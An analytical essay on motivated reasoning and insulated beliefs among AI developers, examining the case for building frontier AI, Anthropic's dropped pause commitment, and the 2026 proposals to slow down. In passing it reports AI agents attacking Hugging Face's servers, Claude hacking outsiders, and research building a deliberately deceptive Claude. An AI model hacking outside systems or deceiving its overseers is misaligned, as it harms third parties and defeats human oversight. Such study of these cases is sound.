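# Motivated Reasoning and Belief Insulation Among AI Developers and Policy Actors

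## What motivated reasoning and insulated beliefs are

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach, usually without the reasoner noticing. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in students judging their own traits and in voters judging politics. It matters in artificial intelligence because a few companies are building a technology that some of their own senior staff think could kill everyone, and have staked a great deal of money and reputation on the belief that they are right to build it. That belief may be correct, but its holders might have reached it even if it were not.

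In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he thought the risk from present models was low. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but was still working at Anthropic when he wrote this.

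*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, acknowledges that the company is in a "peculiar position". It calls this a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He wants the industry to slow down. So does Sam Altman of OpenAI, though he said that "pacing" does not mean stopping (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

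Someone can consistently believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part. A person who believes this can find the 10% appalling and still build with a clear conscience. Their decision depends on the belief that taking part lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is much harder to check than the danger itself and much more pleasant to believe.

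### The people concerned

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind.

Their staff hold differing views. CBS News reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Investors have the clearest interest in AI development continuing. At Anthropic, that interest is hard to separate from the company's ideals because its constitution describes commercial success as central to the company's mission, so a belief that serves one will tend to serve the other.

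Policy actors are the officials, legislators, advisers, lobbyists and researchers who shape AI policy. They too have convenient beliefs. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports two reactions to Amodei's proposal to slow down. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each reaction suits the policy its government was already pursuing.

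### Kunda's account

Most later research on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review by Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use on a problem. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

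There is fairly encouraging evidence that accuracy goals reduce bias. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, subjects who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in Philip Tetlock's studies, the warning helped only if it came before subjects saw the evidence. Subjects warned afterwards were as biased as those who got no warning. This finding may not carry over to companies, but if it does, scrutiny that comes after a developer has reached a conclusion is too late to improve its reasoning.

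Experiments by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong show how directional goals affect memory. They led some subjects to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Subjects who had learned to value introversion recalled introverted memories first, and recalled more of them. In a further study, they also recalled them faster. The subjects were not lying. Everyone has some memories of both kinds, and the trait subjects wanted to have determined which kind they searched for first.

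Motivation changed people's beliefs only within limits. Extraverts who heard that introversion was good for them shifted towards it but still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, subjects who had agreed to tell someone else that a dull task was great fun later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, while subjects who had not been asked to do so rated it −0.45. Their opinions had shifted, but remained far less favourable than what they had told the other person. Kunda concluded that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a justification that would satisfy a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they cannot. If they succeed, they have what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two colleagues, called an "illusion of objectivity". They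 think their case is sound and do not notice that a different wish would have led them to a different one.

This limit matters a good deal when the reasoners are clever. Motivated reasoning in a research laboratory should look like a well-made argument that leaves out some considerations, so the polish of a chief executive's essay is almost no evidence of whether its reasoning is motivated. It is also unclear whether ability protects people from bias. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) found that the research was divided. In some studies, people with stronger scientific reasoning showed less bias, while in others they used their skill to rationalise what they already thought. Some recent work finds no stable differences between individuals.

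There is more agreement about the conditions that encourage motivated reasoning. Bias seems to grow when the evidence is ambiguous and the belief is close to a person's identity. Clear feedback limits it. For example, an athlete cannot keep believing in a talent that every race disproves. Someone who believes that their company's presence lowers the risk of catastrophe is answering an ambiguous question, has built a career around the answer, and gets no such feedback. These conditions are a reason to look for motivated reasoning, but they fall well short of showing that it is present.

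### Insulated and self-confirming beliefs

A belief is insulated if its holder would keep it whatever plausible evidence arrived, because they do not look for contrary evidence, do not hear it, or explain it away. For example, a man who is sure his old car is reliable never has it inspected. His family have given up mentioning the noise it makes, and he blames last winter's two breakdowns on the cold. The car may well be reliable, but he would think so even if it were not.

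Hutmacher and colleagues report that people generally prefer to read and hear what agrees with them, though the strength of the preference varies a lot between studies, and that even clinical psychologists show it when making diagnoses. But people can pay attention to opposing evidence without being open to it. Highly prejudiced people, for example, pay close attention to facts that contradict a stereotype in order to explain them away. A developer that reads its critics and commissions hostile reviews could be considering their criticism or looking for ways to dismiss it. The way to tell is whether the criticism ever changes its plans.

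It also helps to ask what would change the holder's mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is a weak guard against insulation because it makes stopping depend on a change of belief, and an insulated belief does not change. A condition that outsiders could observe, such as a specific result on a specific test, would be harder to explain away.

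A self-confirming belief leads its holder to act in ways that produce apparent support for it. For example, a manager decides that a new employee cannot handle difficult work and gives her only trivial tasks. After a year, he correctly points out that she has achieved nothing difficult. He may be quite open to evidence, but his own decision produced some of the evidence he is relying on.

Both camps in the argument over AI accuse each other of holding self-fulfilling beliefs. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Amodei calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Presumably people who are sure of failure do not do the work that might prevent it. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces other companies to race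 too. If so, a developer that builds because it expects its rivals to build anyway will see them speed up and feel vindicated, even though it caused part of the speedup. Amodei concedes some of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". It is very hard to say how much of the acceleration Anthropic has caused, since no one can observe the industry without Anthropic in it.

### Four explanations for a suspicious belief

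Suppose a survey found that employees of frontier developers are far more likely than outsiders to believe that their own company makes the world safer. That result would look bad, but it would fit four different explanations, all of which could be partly true at once.

The employees may be right. They see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not. If their belief is well founded, people with the same information but no stake should reach it too, and the employees should revise it when the evidence changes, including in directions they dislike.

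The belief that AI is dangerous does reasonably well by this standard. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a veteran of the field, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, and Christiano once co-wrote a safety paper with Amodei. More importantly, they agree about the danger, which a person can fully accept while still thinking that Anthropic should close.

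Amodei's change of mind is also some evidence that his beliefs are not fully insulated, since he moved toward an unwelcome conclusion. He says that a summer of faster progress, together with an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, convinced him that the industry must slow down. This changed his view of how fast to build AI, but not whether to build it.

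Selection can create a gap between the beliefs of insiders and outsiders without anyone reasoning badly. People who already think a careful company does good apply to work there, and people who stop thinking so leave. If selection explains the gap, it should exist on an employee's first day and should not widen with years of service. Amodei reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and Coxon's resignation removes one dissenter from any future survey of the staff. But Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want the job have a reason to praise the company's practices whether or not those practices drew them.

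Strategic speech means saying what serves one's interests while privately believing something else. Only this explanation predicts that people will tell a journalist something different from what they tell a friend, an anonymous survey or a bookmaker. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's first essay. On that reading, the company talks up the danger to make its product sound powerful. Coxon describes the reverse. He says executives choose phrasing that sounds sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, but if he is right, developers do misrepresent their views in public, by sounding less worried than they are.

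In motivated reasoning, the person sincerely holds the belief, so their private and public statements match. If they gain a new interest in the answer but no new information, their belief should drift towards that interest. They should also hold an unwelcome study to a higher standard than an equally good welcome one. The drift distinguishes motivated reasoning from well-founded belief and from selection, where a new interest should not change what the person believes, and from strategic speech, where it should change only what they say publicly.

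The last comparison is the hardest in practice because what people want to be true is usually what they already believe. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. A researcher who dismisses an alarming result may be protecting her job, or her other knowledge may give her good reason to expect that the result is wrong. Kunda faced the same objection from critics who had reinterpreted motivational experiments in purely cognitive terms during the 1970s. Part of the reply was that in studies like Festinger and Carlsmith's, the shift in attitude disappeared when subjects had little choice about what they said, which is odd if only information matters but makes sense if people are defending their self-image. More recent experiments that measure wishes and prior beliefs separately find that both contribute. Both probably contribute among AI developers too, but how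 much each does is an open question.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A financial interest is not enough to show that someone's reasoning is motivated. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of why people doubt that AI is dangerous, lists conflict of interest among the causes. He writes that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development will struggle to accept that the product may be unsafe, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. He also cites oil companies that dismissed worries about the climate "despite knowing better", but that is strategic speech rather than motivated reasoning.

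The salary argument has turned out to be a poor guide to what insiders would come to believe. Hubinger's salary depends on AI, and so does that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that the moment "calls for extreme caution". Both understand the danger well. If their salaries are affecting their judgement, the effect is likely to be in how they compare building AI with abstaining.

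Proving that a belief is biased does not settle whether it is true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain company is the safest developer, and the company then announces that it is. Suppose also that the company would announce this 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. The outsider should therefore move from 30% to about 31%. An independent auditor who would approve a deserving company 80% of the time and an undeserving one 20% of the time has a ratio of 4, so the auditor's approval should move the outsider from 30% to about 63%. The company's bias makes its announcement very weak evidence for the claim, but does not make it evidence against the claim, so an outsider who dropped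 to 5% in response would be making a mistake.

Mowshowitz comes close to this mistake but avoids it. Amodei holds that careful practice can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may explain why Amodei holds the view, but it has no bearing on whether careful practice can do so much, which is a question about AI systems. Mowshowitz grants that there is important truth in the view. He disagrees for a separate reason, which is that he thinks the safety standard Anthropic is encouraging others to match is far too low.

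Some remedies for motivated reasoning work without anyone having to determine whose motives are at fault. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems. It recommends that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) go to challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find what is wrong with it. These challengers can find a flaw without knowing whether wishful thinking or an honest oversight caused it.

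## Stating the case for building so that evidence could count against it

The case for building is the argument that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway and do it worse. Developers usually give it in a sentence or two, and in that form no finding can trouble it, because nobody has said what the finding would have to be. Set out in full, it has four premises:

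1. Powerful AI is coming whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. Safety work and influence need a place at the frontier.
4. Our taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

The argument needs all four. In the invented example used earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part. Suppose the company's care and influence remove seven percentage points of risk, and its effect on the race adds two. If the effect on the race is eight points instead, taking part raises the risk to 16%. The company could also be wrong about inevitability. If there is only a 60% chance that anyone would build the technology without it, staying out carries a risk of 0.6 × 15%, or 9%, which is lower than the 10% from taking part. The benefits of AI would count in favor of taking part, but a developer who relies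 on them is making a different argument.

### The founding texts

Sam Altman made the argument for building AI to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk had no laboratory yet, so the belief that they would be more careful than Google was a prediction about how they would behave.

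In September 2017 the founders were using the argument on each other. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, reminded Musk that they had founded the organisation partly because they feared Demis Hassabis might create a dictatorship with AI. He wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 added the premise that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. To address the danger of a race, OpenAI also wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a stopping condition, an event that someone says in advance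 would make them pause or change course. But OpenAI gave itself the power to decide which rivals fit the description, and it still competes with all of them.

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, similarly argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety research needed frontier models, and therefore an institution that could work with large models while putting safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one such project from that year, in which Evan Hubinger was building a deceptive version of Claude to test whether standard training would remove the deception.

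*Core Views* also describes what would count against Anthropic's hopes. It sets out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI is to make safe. In the pessimistic one, the company's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and to sound the alarm. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. The warning is candid, but it means that years of good results would do little to show which world the company was in. The scenarios also cover only the difficulty of the technical problem, so Anthropic could learn that the problem was easy and still be wrong about its own effect on the race.

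### What a false premise would look like

The "we" in "whatever we do" can mean one company or all of them. The claim about one company has come close to being tested. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, which suggests that one company's restraint could not have prevented it. But Anthropic then had roughly 50 staff. It now leads the field alongside OpenAI, and Alberto thinks other developers will find it hard to catch up, so a pause by one of the leaders might have effects that the 2022 delay did not.

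If the premise is false for the industry as a whole, rivals should slow down when a leader does, and governments should be able to agree on limits and verify that they are kept. So far the companies have been more willing to slow down than the governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Dario Amodei's call to do so, while Donald Trump rejected it and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, in a passage that The Week's *Anthropic* reprinted in November 2026, objected that no vision of the future is inevitable. He is right in that humanity could stop if it chose to, but a chief executive can agree with him and still expect the other companies to carry on.

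One way to find out how much a developer relies on inevitability is to ask whether it would want a halt that bound everybody. Mowshowitz, taking up a request from the blogger Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to answer this question, and Amodei has partly done so. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, as well as the danger of authoritarian states building it first. If he would oppose even a halt that every rival had joined, then inevitability is not a crux for him, meaning that proof the race could be stopped would not change his mind.

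When several companies each claim to be more careful than whoever would lead without them, their claims can conflict. If OpenAI would lead without Anthropic, and Anthropic would lead without OpenAI, at most one of them can be right. A company can also make itself look careful by choosing a less careful rival for comparison. OpenAI's founders compared themselves with Google, while a New York Times writer quoted in The Week describes Amodei as comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and the Chinese government. To test its claim, a company would have to name who would most likely lead without it, then let outsiders compare the two on the same measures, preferably without knowing whose model was whose. If the claim is false, the company's models should misbehave and its safeguards should fail as often as the rival's.

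CA23 (2026), one of Anthropic's harsher critics, thinks the company would pass part of this test. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23's critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary, visible ways. Anthropic's record on candour is weaker. It told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, included the episode in a list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduced with Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

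If safety work did not require being at the frontier, researchers without their own frontier model would make equally useful discoveries, and companies further back would still influence the leaders. The second has happened to some extent. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety policies like Anthropic's, and TIME described Anthropic at the time as the smallest and least well-financed of the frontier companies. According to CA23, Anthropic has also probably improved its competitors' practices. Anthropic already had a frontier model in 2024, so this is evidence that a company can influence others without being far ahead, but only weak evidence about companies with no frontier model.

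Anthropic has been inconsistent about where it needs to stand relative to its rivals. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company can still influence rivals to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. But Calvin's list includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". If the footnote is right, Anthropic could give up some of its position to be more cautious, which it could hardly ever do if the comment is right.

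The research half of the premise has become stronger with time. Amodei compares studying alignment on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine. If he is right, frontier models are much more useful to safety researchers now than they were in 2023, when Anthropic was already citing the need to study such models as a reason to build them. His proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies would also test whether a safety organisation needs to train frontier models itself. If visitors with an employee's access can do the important research, it needs only access.

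The premise about speed is false if the company's actions lead rivals to bring releases forward and spend more. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's own chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these are ordinary business and predate his call to slow down. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy, but the premise still concerns these activities, because rivals respond to a frontier company's ordinary business.

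CA23 suggests a measure that outsiders could check, the length of Anthropic's lead. According to CA23, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then finish the job and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that secures the world against dangerous AI. The plan's benefit depends on the length of the lead, which CA23 predicts will be less than a month. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a lead of several months early in 2026 and probably gave up much of it by delaying a model called Mythos. Both could be right, since leads change. But if the lead is under a month when the pause is due, Anthropic will have little safety work to offset years of acceleration.

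Someone who accepts every premise of the case for building may still think developers owe more than they are giving. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. We would expect a developer who sincerely regretted the race to put a lot of effort into ending it.

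### The pause commitment and its removal

Anthropic's best-known stopping condition was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level paired a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon, belonged at level 3 and needed much stronger security and protection against misuse. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, the company would pause training until they were.

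The policy specified a kind of test, a kind of result and what would follow, which made it far better than a promise to stop if the company ever came to think it should. Its main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests and decided what they meant. Even the first version also allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

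The commitment had some effect. Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards in place, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea of such a framework into law. But some people already doubted that the commitment would hold under pressure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, asked whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their promises if doing so meant falling behind.

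In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes as goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

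The company also said that Washington had become hostile to regulation, so no law was going to hold competitors to the same rules. It added that the policy had failed to produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic and was not there when it made the commitments, said specific commitments had been the wrong strategy and aspirational goals were better.

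Some of this was new information. In 2023 Anthropic could not have known how the politics would turn out, and it may reasonably have expected the tests to produce clearer results. But anyone could have pointed out then that competitors would overtake a company that paused alone, and a promise to pause alone is only worth making if the company intends to keep it when that happens.

Mowshowitz objects that people relied on the promise. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but says that it broke its word and made future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. Futurism called the justification spurious and pointed to the timing, since officials were threatening Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract. The timing is poor evidence that Anthropic gave in, because the officials were angry that it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance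 and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic were willing to drop any principle for money, it could have given up that restriction. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had the commitment when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion, but does not claim that the money caused the change. It considers Kaplan's logic sound, and finds this worrying because the commitment could disappear without anyone having to lie.

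In a later post, Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the moment requires. Anthropic could accept that and still make its case for building, because the argument only requires it to be safer than whoever would take its place. But the argument also allows a company's standards to fall as long as its rivals' standards are lower.

Scott Alexander has given probably the best defence of refusing to stop unless others do too. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably will not happen. Without one, many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on companies that take alignment seriously, so pressing those companies to stop would give up that chance. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone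 needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm, as Jacob Coxon did, do have an effect. They disagree mostly about how likely a global pause is and how much the careful companies could achieve without one, and evidence bears on both questions.

The main problem for anyone trying to tell whether the developers' belief is insulated is that Anthropic removed its stopping condition before it was triggered. Observers therefore could not see whether the company would have stopped. Under the old policy, the company had to ask whether its safeguards were good enough. It now asks whether a pause would help, given what everyone else is doing, and it can always answer no as long as one reckless competitor exists.

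### Immunizing strategies

In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman define an immunizing strategy as an argument that people bring in from outside a belief system to support it, and that makes the system more or less invulnerable to evidence and criticism. When the protection is part of the belief system itself, they call it an epistemic defence mechanism. Psychoanalysis is the classic example. The analyst takes a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as confirmation, and takes angry rejection as resistance, which also counts as confirmation. Conspiracy theorists do much the same when they treat a lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up.

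Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* accuses Anthropic of "unfalsifiable circular logic". The charge has some merit, because the company took rivals copying its safety policy as a sign that its strategy was working, but took rivals racing ahead as a reason to keep building without the pledge. A LessWrong post called *anthropic has solved alignment*, which may be satire, takes this reasoning to an extreme. It argues that releasing the brake was aligned because "a dead company saves nobody."

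Developers have a good reply to the charge that they treat any outcome as support for building. A fire brigade that sees fewer fires may say that its prevention work is succeeding, and one that sees more may say that the town needs it more than ever, and both can be right. The town can check by looking at similar towns with no fire brigade. Nobody can look at a similar world without Anthropic, but the company did not contrive that limitation. Anthropic also admitted in version 3 of its policy that several of its hopes for the policy had not come true, which it would not have done if its beliefs were fully insulated from evidence.

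Anthropic's response to those admissions is harder to defend. The failures led it to weaken the commitment but apparently did not reduce its confidence in the strategy behind it. Nine months later Amodei wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy", without saying what record would have counted against it. In his reply to Calvin, he conceded that Anthropic had handled several matters badly, and Mowshowitz takes him to mean that the right number of errors is not zero. That is true of any company, but Amodei also gave no idea of how many errors would be too many, and without that no list of errors could count against Anthropic.

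Amodei also told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day. He still went through the complaints, disputing some and accepting others. Had he used the remark to dismiss them, it would have been a clear example of an immunizing strategy, because every attack would have counted as a sign that the company was doing well.

Critics can protect their beliefs in the same way. Amodei pointed out that someone could find an ulterior motive behind every costly thing Anthropic has done. If a critic attributes a release to greed and a delay to marketing, the company has no way to prove him wrong.

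On balance, each premise is open to evidence, but the loose version of the argument is well protected from it because defenders can switch between premises. Someone who shows that the industry could agree to stop may be told that AI will cure diseases, and someone who questions the benefits may be told that AI is coming anyway. Each reply is reasonable on its own. A developer could remove the problem by saying which premises, if false, would lead it to give up the project, and what evidence would convince it that they were false.

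### The proposals to slow down

In 2026 both leading American developers asked for limits on their own industry. If they did so because they had changed their minds, they should now accept something they used to deny, be able to say what persuaded them, and behave differently.

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required transparency. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. In September, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors prompted him to call for the industry to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination between companies in democracies, then agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning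 About The Race They Started* reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Alongside his second essay, at the end of November, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The company had also already told investors, in its October prospectus, about a delay of more than a month. That earlier disclosure is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also supports the company's claim, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that the company probably did move something.

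The evaluators have been a partial success. Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent, but reports that the companies have intellectual property to protect and so are not giving evaluators full employee-like access.

OpenAI's proposal followed on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

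OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten scores about 10. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. OpenAI also said that in September it had paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, and that the pause had somewhat weakened its competitive position. It argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors.

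Both companies now see AI development as less inevitable. In 2015 Altman thought it almost impossible to stop AI, and he now thinks that companies could agree on how far to take it. Amodei thinks governments and companies together can control the pace. Neither expects the technology to go away, but the claim that it will arrive whatever we do has become the weaker, more hopeful claim that it will arrive whatever any one of us does. Both companies also report having slowed some of their own work before any agreement. That fits poorly with the argument for removing the pause commitment, since Kaplan had said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training.

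The rest is closer to restatement. Amodei writes that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same", and he has not withdrawn his earlier opposition to a pause. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from, so in his account the company was right both then and now. This may be correct, but someone changing course without admitting a mistake would give the same account. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In its Charter, it had already promised to give way under certain conditions, and had at least suggested a trigger of better-than-even odds within two years. Accounts of the new proposal give no perplexity score at which a developer must stop and no test that would show its monitoring to be inadequate.

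## How a developer's success can strengthen its reasons to build

A developer that grows for several years without a disaster will become more confident in its strategy. The more likely this success would have been even if the strategy were wrong, the less the developer's confidence should rise.

### What a good year is worth

Suppose a developer is 50% confident that its strategy lowers total risk, and then grows for another year without a catastrophe. Such a year might have a probability of 0.9 if the strategy lowers risk and 0.8 if it doesn't, because a company with a harmful strategy would usually grow and avoid catastrophe too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, so each good year multiplies the developer's odds by 1.125. Five good years would move the odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, raising its confidence from 50% to about 64%.

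Now suppose the developer thinks a bad strategy would have failed by now, and puts the probability of a good year if the claim is false at only 0.3. The ratio becomes 3, and five good years bring the odds to 243 to 1. The developer ends up more than 99% sure of the claim after the same five years.

Both sums assume that the years are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, one good year does not make the next more likely. Real years are not independent. If AI models were too weak to cause a catastrophe in any of the five years, all five would have passed without one whatever the company did. In the extreme case, where the first year's outcome determines the others, five good years provide no more evidence than one, and belief should rise only to 53%.

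Even 0.9 against 0.8 probably overstates the difference. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe over a decade is 10% if the strategy works and 15% if it does not, spread evenly over the years. The chance of getting through the first five years is then about 95% if the strategy works and 92% if it does not. Leaving growth aside, five years without a catastrophe should raise the developer's confidence in the strategy from 50% to about 51%.

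Misreading good years also protects the belief from bad ones. On the first set of numbers, a bad year has a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One bad year halves the odds, which cancels about six good years and lowers the developer's confidence from 64% to 47%. On the second set, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, so a bad year is much stronger evidence against the claim, but the developer is already so confident that its confidence falls only to about 97%.

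### Crediting oneself for success

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit success to one's own ability and blame failure on circumstances. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) looked for this bias in chief executives who made repeated acquisitions. The study measured each deal by how the buyer's share price moved on the announcement, which reflects what investors think the deal is worth. Executives' first deals had no effect on the share price, while their later deals lowered it. Executives whose earlier acquisitions had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still cost shareholders money. If skill had produced the early successes, it should have helped with the later deals too.

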